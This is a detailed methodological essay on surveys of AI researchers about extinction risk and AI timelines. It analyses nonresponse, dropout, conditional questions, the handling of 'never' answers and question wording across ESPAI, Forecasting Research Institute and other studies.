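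The case against probabilities is weaker as a criticism of the data ESPAI collected. A probability expresses uncertainty, and the published results show how widely respondents disagreed. ESPAI also asked about eleven more specific scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, and AI Impacts reports that at least a third of respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about each. Most of the narrowing happened later, when people reduced the survey to one median.

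O'Donovan and colleagues also read too much into their result. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the questionnaire left undefined, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). The team collected its answers before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, so the survey does not capture the effect of the most recent advances.

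### Percentages and "1 in X"

Even if researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, the number they give may depend on the format in which they are asked to answer. The most striking evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduced a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated threats to humanity. Ezra Karger and colleagues also put some of the questions to members of the public, who gave a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100.

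In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same public sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of six full orders, or a factor of a million, would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

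The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so separating their effects would require testing each change on its own. One commenter on the announcement blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see "1 in X" used for very rare events, such as lottery wins, and percentages used for events that might well happen, such as an election result. On this view, someone who means only "possible, but very unlikely" would write very different numbers on the two scales. Another commenter expected the many rare examples to matter more than the format.

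Nobody has shown that AI researchers would react in the same way. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because the specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about settled views, since four months of discussion with incentives to persuade barely moved either side. But most ESPAI respondents had given the subject at most a moderate amount of thought, so they are more like the public in this respect. The commenter who blamed the format also noted that even a far smaller effect, of three or four orders of magnitude, would transform the estimates.

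AI Impacts doubts that the finding undermines its results. A respondent who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also had minuscule probabilities in mind. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once, and the lower numbers may not be more reliable. She adds that if careful thought brought people down to tiny probabilities, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower estimates than the rest, but their estimates are somewhat higher.

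These replies work well against the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but less well against the idea that many respondents have no number in mind until someone asks, and then choose one that looks small on the scale in front of them. A commenter on the 2023 results guessed that 5% often meant "small chance, don't know". The best evidence against this is that engaged respondents gave higher estimates, but they also answered in percentages, and people interested in the subject may tend to be more concerned about it.

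The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that 5% measures a settled belief, at least among respondents new to the question, but no reason to replace 5% with one in a million. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's plan for research after the tournament, lists better ways of asking about very small probabilities among its aims.

### Where the two sides part

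Critics and defenders agree that the estimates are rough and that wording affects them. They disagree on four points that further evidence can help to decide:

- Missing answers: Sundin takes the few replies to each extinction question as a sign of a tiny response rate, while AI Impacts puts them down to random assignment.
- Built-in assumptions: Dietterich thinks that telling people to assume HLMI steers them towards alarming answers. Defenders can point out that the extinction questions gave a median of at least 5% without that instruction.
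- Refusals: lilly expects unconcerned researchers to have stayed away, while Grace and Christiano think any such effect too small to overturn the result.
- The choice of experts: Margaret Mitchell wants the ethics conferences included, and the UCL team drew its sample from authors on arXiv, while AI Impacts defends its fixed list of leading venues.

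## Small numbers of answers: random assignment, skipped questions and dropping out

The dispute over missing answers is the easiest of the four to settle, because AI Impacts has published how it distributed its questions and how many people answered them. In the 2022 survey, 738 people responded, but only 149 answered the question about extinction from any advance in AI and 162 the one about loss of control. Sundin's response rate of 4% matches 162 divided by the roughly 4,270 people invited. If every missing answer is read as avoidance, almost four in five respondents avoided the question behind the famous "half of AI researchers" claim.

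AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also assigned its questions at random, so each of its two questions about extinction went to only a minority of respondents.

### How the survey distributed its questions

The full 2022 questionnaire fills 42 printed pages, but AI Impacts told respondents to expect it to take about 15 minutes. The survey software kept it short by randomly choosing which questions each person saw at each stage. In 2023, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For example, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The random choices were independent, except that people kept the same format (filling in years or probabilities) for all their date questions.

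The table shows how many usable answers some of the main questions received, using the counts that Grace and colleagues report.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Share of 738 | Answers in 2023 | Share of 2,778 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcomes of HLMI (given to everyone) | 559 | 76% | 2,704 | 97% |
| Date of HLMI | 461 | 62% | 1,714 | 62% |
| Date of full automation of labor | 202 | 27% | 774 | 28% |
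| Priority of AI safety research | 263 | 36% | 1,329 | 48% |
| Extinction from any advance in AI | 149 | 20% | 1,321 | 48% |
| Extinction from loss of control | 162 | 22% | 661 | 24% |

The question about full automation of labor also drew answers from little more than a quarter of respondents in both years, even though it does not mention extinction and came at the first of seven stages. Low counts like these result from the survey design. The count for the broader extinction question rose in 2023 because AI Impacts gave every respondent some version of the question that year, and about half got the broader version.

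Few people skipped questions. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. If that held for both extinction questions in 2022, at most 180 people saw the one with 162 answers, and at most 18 of them skipped it.

The software chose at random who saw each question, so the difference between the two groups in the formula for nonresponse bias is zero on average, however many answers are missing. The 162 are therefore representative of the respondents, but not of AI researchers in general, because random assignment does not correct for people declining the invitation.

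The one exception in 2022 was that people who had taken part in earlier surveys received the same questions again, so that AI Impacts could track changes in their views. The extinction questions were new that year, so some of these people may have been less likely to see them.

### The cost of a small sample

For a share p based on n randomly chosen answers, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

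In 2022, 81 of the 162 people who answered, or 50%, gave a probability of at least 10%. The 95% margin of error is 7.7 percentage points, so the share among all respondents could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 58%. If all 738 respondents had answered, the margin would have been 3.6 points.

A median of 10% requires about half of the answers to be 10% or higher, and the 2022 answers only just met that condition. A different random selection of respondents could easily have produced a lower median, which would not have supported the headline about "half of AI researchers".

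The 2023 survey was a better test because 661 people answered the same question. This time 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The small 2022 sample was a good reason for caution when people began to quote the result, but it no longer is.

### Skipping and leaving in 2023

The average answer rate in 2023 was 96%, excluding questions about the respondents, questions with written answers and questions that depended on an earlier answer. People most often skipped the question about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, but 90% still answered it.

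Respondents had to answer the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI to continue with the survey. This kept the number of missing answers low, but those who objected to the question had to enter numbers anyway or drop out.

Only 128 respondents (5%) dropped out before the end of the survey, and they could account for nearly all of the 141 who had no usable answer on extinction.

AI Impacts has calculated how much these losses could have distorted the medians in the worst case. It supposes that the 5% who left early were the least worried respondents, and that the least worried 5% of the rest then skipped the extinction question. If 1,000 respondents are ranked from least to most worried, the median is at about person 500. After the least worried 50 leave, that person is number 450 of the remaining 950, or at roughly the 47.5th percentile. If the least worried 5% of the 950 then skip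 the extinction question, the same person is at about the 45th percentile of the answers that the researchers can see.

The worst case is therefore the 47.5th percentile for the outcomes question and the 45th for the three extinction questions combined. The answer at both points is still 5%, so the medians would not change.

These assumptions are harsher than the actual counts. Only 74 of the 2,778 respondents have no answer to the outcomes question, so the worst case is the 48.6th percentile. For the extinction questions, the worst case is the 47.3rd percentile.

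However, the calculation omits the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, about 15% of the 3,270 who opened it. About 1,563 people gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, which is 58% of those who answered the outcomes question but only 48% of everyone who opened the survey. If all those who opened the survey but didn't answer that question would have answered below 5%, the true median would be slightly lower, at just under 5%.

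The median would return to 5% if only 72 (13%) of the 566 people who opened the survey but did not answer the outcomes question gave 5% or more. Many of the 492 probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up. By then, half of respondents had seen a page about more familiar harms, such as misinformation and inequality. Missing answers from people who opened the survey therefore cannot explain the 5% median, although the far larger group who never opened it might hold different views.

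AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more participants would have quit when they saw those questions. This is weaker evidence, because respondents had already spent time on the survey and were expecting $50, which gave them a reason to continue even if they disliked the questions.

### Heavier losses in 2022

The reassuring figures for 2023 do not apply to 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the questionnaire. The critics were right that many answers were missing for reasons other than random assignment, but the extinction questions were not the main cause. They came after stage 6, and most of the loss had happened by stage 3, when 559 people answered the outcomes question, only 23 more than finished the survey.

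The totals do not show why people stopped answering. Some may have been put off by the outcomes question, which gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad result and was the first in the 2022 questionnaire to mention extinction. Others may have run out of time, or left at stage 2, which asked whether machines would become vastly better than humans at every profession.

The same worst-case calculation is less reassuring here. If the 179 people without an answer to the outcomes question were the least worried of the 738, the true median would be at the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of those answers were 0% and their median was 5%, so the true median could be anywhere from just above 0% to 5%. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would fall from 48% to 36%.

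That share did fall to 38% in 2023, when nearly everyone finished the survey. Lower dropout may explain the fall, but the 2023 survey also covered four more venues and followed an eventful year for AI. On the loss-of-control question, the share who gave at least 10% barely changed between the two years, which is evidence against a dropout effect. The evidence that dropout inflated the 2022 results is therefore mixed, and the 2023 figures are safer to cite.

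### Other surveys with larger losses

In the survey on machine consciousness by Dreksler and colleagues, 502 of the 582 researchers (86.3%) completed every part. Members of the American public answered a version without the final experimental questions, and 91.2% of them completed it. That version took a median of 18 minutes instead of 30. Its shorter length may have raised the completion rate, though the two groups differed in many other ways. Dreksler and colleagues showed the four main blocks of questions in random order, a useful precaution that keeps people who drop out from mostly missing the same topic.

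Studies that question the same people repeatedly give them more chances to drop out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 kinds of harm in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 specialists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

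The last column of the table applies the worst-case calculation to a question at the end of each study. It shows where the true median would lie among the recorded answers if everyone who dropped out would have given the lowest answers.

| Study | Started | Finished | Share | Worst case for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 536 | 73% | 31st percentile |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 2,650 | 95% | 48th percentile |
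| Dreksler and colleagues | 582 | 502 | 86% | 42nd percentile |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 214 | 79% | 36th percentile |

### How departures can look like agreement

Dropout from a Delphi study can distort the measured agreement as well as the average. For ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly at the median.

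Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable the public is to some risk. In the first round, 13 choose 4, three choose 5 and four choose 2. The median is 4, and 16 of the 20 answers (80%) are within one point of it, which is too few for consensus. Three of the four who chose 2 then drop out, and everyone else keeps the same answer. In the last round, 16 of the 17 remaining answers (94%) are within one point of the median and 13 (76%) are exactly at it. The group now meets both conditions for consensus, and its average has risen from 3.75 to 4.06, only because three people dropped out.

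This example loses 15% of the panel, which is less than the 21% who did not complete all three rounds of the real study. In small groups, even fewer departures can change the result. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. If 32 of 36 experts are close to the median, the group just misses the 90% threshold, but it passes if one of the four outliers leaves.

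It is harder to tell whether dissenters are more likely to leave. An expert who learns that almost everyone disagrees with her may decide that another round is pointless, or she may stay to argue her case. Many people presumably leave because they are busy, which would do little harm unless busy experts hold different views. Saeri and colleagues made it easier to stay by filling in each person's earlier answers in advance. Their panel still disagreed about a lot at the end. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on just 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". If dissenters did leave, their departure did not produce agreement everywhere, but it could still have pushed individual ratings over the consensus threshold.

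Their best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. This result does not depend on the consensus rule, but the probabilities are averages across the experts, so departures could still change it if the final figures exclude the people who left. For example, if the 79% who stayed gave an average of 11% and the others would have given 5%, the average for the full panel would be 9.7%, just below 10%.

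If the first-round ratings of the 58 experts who did not complete the study are similar to those of the 214 who did, departures probably did not create the agreement. Measuring agreement among only those 214 in the first and last rounds would show how much of the change came from people revising their answers. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can try both comparisons wherever the files include the earlier ratings.

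## Assumptions and filters inside the questions

Thomas Dietterich objected that ESPAI tells respondents to assume HLMI and then asks how badly things might turn out. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist can still answer the question honestly, but readers who don't know about the assumption will take the answer as a forecast of what will happen.

### How an assumption drops out

Surveys that ask when advanced AI will arrive often tell respondents to assume that progress will not be seriously disrupted. A 2011 conference poll by Sandberg and Bostrom asked for dates on the assumption that no global catastrophe halts progress. Müller and Bostrom later told respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI uses the same words for HLMI. A world war would clearly count as a disruption, but a ban on training large AI systems might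 not, since it would not affect most of science. Respondents who expect such a ban have to decide for themselves whether to take it into account.

Both surveys also asked about the long-run impact on humanity on the assumption that HLMI "will at some point exist". Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The abstract gives this as a chance of "about one in three" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad, without stating the condition. A careful reader can infer it, because a development can only turn out badly if it happens. But someone who repeats the result as "experts see a one-in-three chance that AI will be bad for humanity" has dropped the condition.

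*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides a more recent example. It reports on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers forecasting questions every month. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, if it happens at all, and the median answer was 2050. The text states that condition, but the heading above it omits it and reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

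Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). Her overall chance would reach 50% in the year by which she is 62.5% sure AGI will have arrived, assuming it ever does, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The panel's medians put the 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so that year would be about 2057. Dropping the condition makes the forecast about seven years later.

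### From a conditional probability to an overall one

The law of total probability connects the two kinds of estimate. With the vertical bar read as "given", it is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | HLMI) × P(HLMI) + P(catastrophe | no HLMI) × P(no HLMI)

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% on the assumption that HLMI will exist, and gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing. Catastrophes in the case where HLMI exists then contribute 5% × 60% = 3% to her overall estimate. Less capable AI could also cause a disaster, for example by helping terrorists design a virus. If she puts that risk at 1% in the case where HLMI never exists, it adds 1% × 40% = 0.4 percentage points, and her overall estimate is 3.4%. It would be 5% only if she thought a catastrophe just as likely without HLMI as with it.

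The correction is small for people who are nearly sure that HLMI will come and large for sceptics. Dietterich's complaint is strongest for sceptics who think HLMI would be very dangerous. A researcher who gives HLMI only a 10% chance might, for this reason, answer 30% to ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes. Her implied estimate of the overall risk through HLMI is 3%, yet she appears in the results among the most alarmed respondents.

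The group's median overall risk depends on which people gave which answers, so multiplying the group's median risk by its median probability of HLMI does not correct the published figure. In the table, three imaginary researchers give the same two sets of answers in both cases, but A and C swap their answers about risk.

| Researcher | Chance of HLMI | Case 1: risk given HLMI | Case 1: overall risk | Case 2: risk given HLMI | Case 2: overall risk |
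|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 1% | 0.95% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 18% | 30% | 18% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Median | 60% | 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 0.95% |

Multiplying the medians gives 3% in both cases, while the true median is 4.75% in one and 0.95% in the other. Multiplying the averages also gives too low a figure if people who expect HLMI tend to think it dangerous, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is then positive.

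The right method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median. This can't be done with ESPAI, because respondents were asked when HLMI will be feasible but not whether it ever will be. The closest substitute is the probability of HLMI within 40 years, which about half of the people who got the date question gave. Their median was 50%, which excludes the chance that HLMI first becomes feasible after that.

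### What happens to "never"

Müller and Bostrom left respondents who ticked "never" out of their published dates. This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only seven people ticked it. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 respondents falls at about the 52nd percentile of the answers that gave a year. At the 90% level, where 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never", the median moves to about the 60th percentile. The "nine in ten chance by 2075" in the abstract is therefore too early as a description of the whole group. The medians could have included these people, because a median depends only on the order of the answers and, unlike an average, doesn't require a number for "never".

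An older poll that they reprint shows how much such an omission can matter. In 2006, organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never and 23 said within 50 years. Those 23 are 19% of all respondents, but 32% of those who thought it would ever happen.

ESPAI has no box for "never", so respondents who are asked for years have to type the word into a field meant for a number. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years, and they report that this value did not affect the results. In the 2022 survey, they used the latest year that any other respondent had given.

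Very few respondents entered 100 million years, the number that stood for "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw averages. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. About 875 people answered in this format, so four answers of 100 million years would produce almost exactly that mean. For a 50% chance, the mean was 1,310 years. Nobody can have answered "never" to that question, because a single such answer would have raised the mean above 100,000 years.

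That is about 0.5% of respondents at the 90% level, compared with 16.5% in the earlier survey. ESPAI's definition of HLMI is much more demanding, which should have made "never" more common. A decade of rapid progress and the different respondents may explain part of the difference. But some of it probably comes from the form, since ticking a box is easier than typing a word where the form asks for a number.

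### An assumption added in the analysis

The other half of ESPAI's respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and had no way to answer "never". The analysts inferred these respondents' beliefs about later dates by fitting gamma curves to their answers. Every gamma curve rises towards 100% over time, so it cannot represent the belief that HLMI will probably never exist.

For example, suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 years and 34% within 40 years. She also thinks that if it has not arrived by then, it never will. The simplest kind of gamma curve passes through all three of her answers:

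F(t) = 1 − 0.9^(t/10)

This curve reaches 50% after 66 years and 90% after about 220 years. She believes that HLMI will probably never exist, but the analysis records her as nearly certain that it will. The assumption that HLMI is coming was not in the question and enters only when the curve is fitted.

This affects distant dates more than near ones. The 50% year for HLMI, 2047, was 24 years away at the time of the survey, within the period respondents answered about directly. The 50% year for full automation of labor, 2116, was 93 years away. Respondents who gave probabilities for that milestone did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median for 50 years was only 10%. Their forecasts after 2073 come entirely from the curve, so 2116 depends much more on the assumption that automation will eventually happen.

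Adamczewski tested several other choices in the analysis. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly, and some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers, the combined forecast barely changed. But every alternative he tried was still a distribution over dates, so it also eventually reaches 100%. His results show that the shape of the curve matters little, but they do not test the assumption that the milestone will come.

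The method of combining respondents' curves mattered far more. ESPAI averages the probabilities for each year, whereas he preferred the median. The two differ most for full automation of labor. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%, so the average falls in between, where there are few curves. The table compares the published method, as he recalculated it, with his preferred version, which also combines the two milestones with equal weight.

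| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation gives 2110 for full automation, while the journal paper gives 2116, a small difference compared with the others. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. Because no version is clearly right, there is good reason to distrust any forecast that gives only one year.

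### Why 2047 and 2116 differ

The assumption that science continues undisturbed came before the questions about HLMI, but not before those about full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason for the gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts. The abstract of their paper gives the HLMI dates on the condition that "science continues undisrupted".

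Other writers who give a date mostly give the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave dates for both milestones, and 13 gave neither. He recommends publishing a single combined forecast so that nobody can choose the date they like. But this forecast mixes answers that carried the assumption with answers that did not, and the short description he suggests for readers doesn't mention the assumption.

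The assumption that science continues undisturbed is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Suppose it were the only difference between the questions. Under that assumption, the forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, while full automation reaches only 10% by 2037. A forecaster who held both views would have to put the chance of avoiding a major disruption until 2037 below one half, because any higher chance would bring full automation above 10%. Few AI researchers can have thought in 2023 that a major disruption was more likely than not within 14 years.

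The gap already appears in the raw answers, so the curves did not cause it either. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. When they instead gave probabilities for 20 years ahead, the medians were 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and estimate its date. This makes people think of difficult cases, while the HLMI question lets them think of "every task" in the abstract. A survey would have to vary the order and the assumption independently to separate the explanations, and ESPAI has not done this. Until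 then, the gap is better evidence that the forecasts depend on how the questions are asked than that researchers expect disruption.

### Whether respondents notice the conditions

If respondents take conditions into account, changing the condition should change their answers. ESPAI 2023 asked about catastrophe in four ways, which allows a rough test of this.

| Question | Condition or limit | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
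|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | HLMI will exist | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from any AI advance | None | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control | One cause only | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from any AI advance | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers that assumed HLMI will exist were the lowest of the four, even though that assumption should raise the estimate by removing the possibility that the most dangerous technology never arrives. The comparison is imperfect because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and some may have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

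Limiting the question to loss of control should logically lower the estimate, but the answers were slightly higher, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. Only the time limit had the expected effect. It lowered the share of respondents who gave at least 10% by six percentage points, a little more than chance would explain.

The similar medians are, on their own, weaker evidence of a robust result than AI Impacts takes them to be. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a respondent whose belief falls from 5% to 4% because of a condition may still write 5%. The medians would be similar if researchers held firm views, but also if respondents skimmed the conditions and wrote down a general level of worry. The means and the shares above 10% fit the second explanation better, at least for the assumption about HLMI.

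If respondents ignored the instruction to assume HLMI, their answers are already overall estimates, and multiplying them by the chance of HLMI would make them too low. We don't need to know whether they did so to interpret the median, because the question without that condition also gave 5%. Dietterich's objection therefore has little effect on this best-known figure, as long as people cite the unconditional question. It applies fully to other results from the outcomes question, such as the finding that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. That finding assumes HLMI exists, and a researcher who doubts it ever will could still hold the same view.

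### What experiments on filter questions found

A survey can also handle doubters with a filter question that asks whether they think the event will happen or whether they have an opinion at all. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested "no opinion" filters on the American public in the 1970s and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked two random halves of a sample the same question, but invited only one half to say they had no opinion.

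In one experiment, respondents were asked whether the leaders of the Soviet Union were basically trying to get along with America. Without a filter explicitly offering the option of having no opinion, about 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% said they didn't know. With the filter, the figures were 39%, 23% and 38%. More than a fifth of the public therefore gave an opinion only when they weren't offered that option. The balance of opinion changed much less. Among those who took a side, 59% agreed without the filter and 63% with it. The experiments usually showed this pattern, though there were exceptions.

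Survey researchers asked people about an obscure farm trade bill that hardly anyone could have known. About three in ten gave an opinion on it, but only one in ten did so when a filter let them say they had none. Some survey answers are therefore guesses people make because an interviewer expects an answer.

ESPAI offers no such option. A filter would probably have removed many of the roughly 620 respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Removing them would not have lowered the median on the extinction questions, because the median for this group was also 5%. But the result would then have described AI researchers who have an opinion on the subject, rather than AI researchers in general.

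Respondents can also answer filter questions inaccurately once they learn that a "yes" leads to more questions. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues (2011) studied this in a telephone survey, mostly about everyday topics. They randomly assigned people to answer the follow-up questions either straight after each filter or after all the filters. Those who got the follow-ups straight after each filter said yes less often to the later filters, apparently because they had noticed that a "no" made the interview shorter.

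This left open which group was telling the truth, since people who answer many filters in a row might get into the habit of saying yes. Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2014) tested this with about 2,400 telephone interviews in Germany, checking some of the answers against official employment records. They found strong evidence that people give false "no" answers to avoid follow-ups, and weaker evidence that they say yes out of habit. Asking all the filters first gave more accurate answers, though the false "no" answers did not appear for every topic.

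The same could happen in a survey about AI. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether AI will ever reach each of ten milestones, and requests three dates after every yes. Busy researchers would soon learn that answering "no" saves time. The later milestones would collect too many answers of "never", and the dates would come only from people who were convinced or patient. ESPAI avoids this by telling everyone to assume that the event will happen, which is a real advantage but creates the problem of conditional answers.

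The best-known results depend little on true filters. AI Impacts made a few ESPAI questions depend on an earlier answer, but it assigned the questions about HLMI, full automation and extinction at random. Müller and Bostrom did not use a filter, but leaving out the "never" answers afterwards had the same effect on the dates. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute came close to using one when it asked for the probability of AGI and then for a year. However, it describes the second question as asking respondents to suppose that AGI will arrive, not as one shown only to those who expected it.

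### A share of votes reported as a probability

An earlier LEAP result shows a more basic way that a published number can differ from the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first forecasts from the panel's 339 experts. One question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to the summary, the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

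Respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Readers complained that this was not a question about the chance of each scenario. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, so a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

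The complaint is correct, and the law of total probability shows how much the difference could matter. A forecaster's expected share of votes for "rapid" is:

expected share = P(rapid) × share if progress is rapid + P(not rapid) × share if it is not

If every panelist would recognise the true scenario, an expected share of 23% choosing "rapid" would mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. If instead 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" when progress was rapid, and 10% would choose it when progress wasn't, the same 23% would correspond to a chance of about 16%. With rates of 80% and 20%, it would correspond to only 5%. When the predicted share is low, mistakes and disagreements on the panel make that share higher than the forecaster's own probability.

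The question also had no option for "none of these". If progress falls short of even the slow scenario, panelists must still choose the closest of the three. A vote for "slow" therefore does not mean everything in that scenario has come true. The slow scenario is also fairly ambitious, with household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours.

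The researchers chose this unusual wording so that the institute could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, since nobody can check objectively which of three long descriptions best fits the world in 2030. They also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that their main findings did not depend on it. Both points are fair, but people were always likely to quote a result about rapid AI progress on its own.

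The institute has corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but not necessarily what the respondents had in mind. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one panelist said afterwards that he had answered as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the first version that respondents "assign probabilities that sum to 100%". The answers alone cannot show how many panelists made the same mistake, but if many did, the original sentence may be closer to what they believed than the corrected one.

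## Whether the researchers who declined think differently

The 2023 ESPAI invitation reached 15,681 researchers who never answered a question. If they think like the 2,778 who did, their absence makes the results less precise but does not bias them. lilly expects the nonrespondents to be less worried than the respondents, while Grace and Christiano doubt that the difference is large. The evidence about the nonrespondents' views is indirect.

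### Two formulas for the bias

The formula for nonresponse bias given earlier multiplies the share of people who did not respond by the gap between respondents' and nonrespondents' average opinions. It holds because the average for everyone invited is the two groups' averages weighted by size. The response rate determines only the first factor, so a low rate makes a large bias possible but does not show that there is one. A survey with a 60% response rate and a 20-point gap is off by 8 points, while one with a 15% response rate and a 2-point gap is off by only 1.7.

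A second formula shows where the gap comes from. Give each person a probability p of responding, known as the response propensity, and an answer y. People count among the respondents in proportion to p, so the respondents' average will be close to mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true average, mean(y), gives:

bias ≈ [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p) = covariance(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance is positive if people with higher answers are also more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated. Researchers who ignore the survey because they are busy lower the response rate, but they bias the results only if busy researchers hold different opinions. The covariance also varies by question, so a survey can be accurate on one subject and misleading on another.

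The survey by Müller and Bostrom shows the formula at work, because its four groups differed in both response rate and opinion.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
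| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

Weighting the four averages by the number of replies gives 17%, close to the published 18%. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives 12%, which implies a bias of 5 points. Dividing the covariance between response rate and opinion, about 1.6 percentage points, by the overall response rate of 31% gives the same bias. This counts only differences between the groups. If the people who replied in each group were also more worried than those who didn't, the bias would be larger.

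### How poorly response rates predict bias

ESPAI's 15% response rate is not enough to discredit it, because survey researchers have found little sign that low response rates reliably produce large errors. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a 2008 analysis in which Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 studies that measured nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between a study's nonresponse rate and the size of its bias. The council also cites Groves (2006), among others, for the point that raising a survey's response rate does not automatically reduce its bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) likewise calls nonresponse rates "poor indicators" of the error in a survey's estimates.

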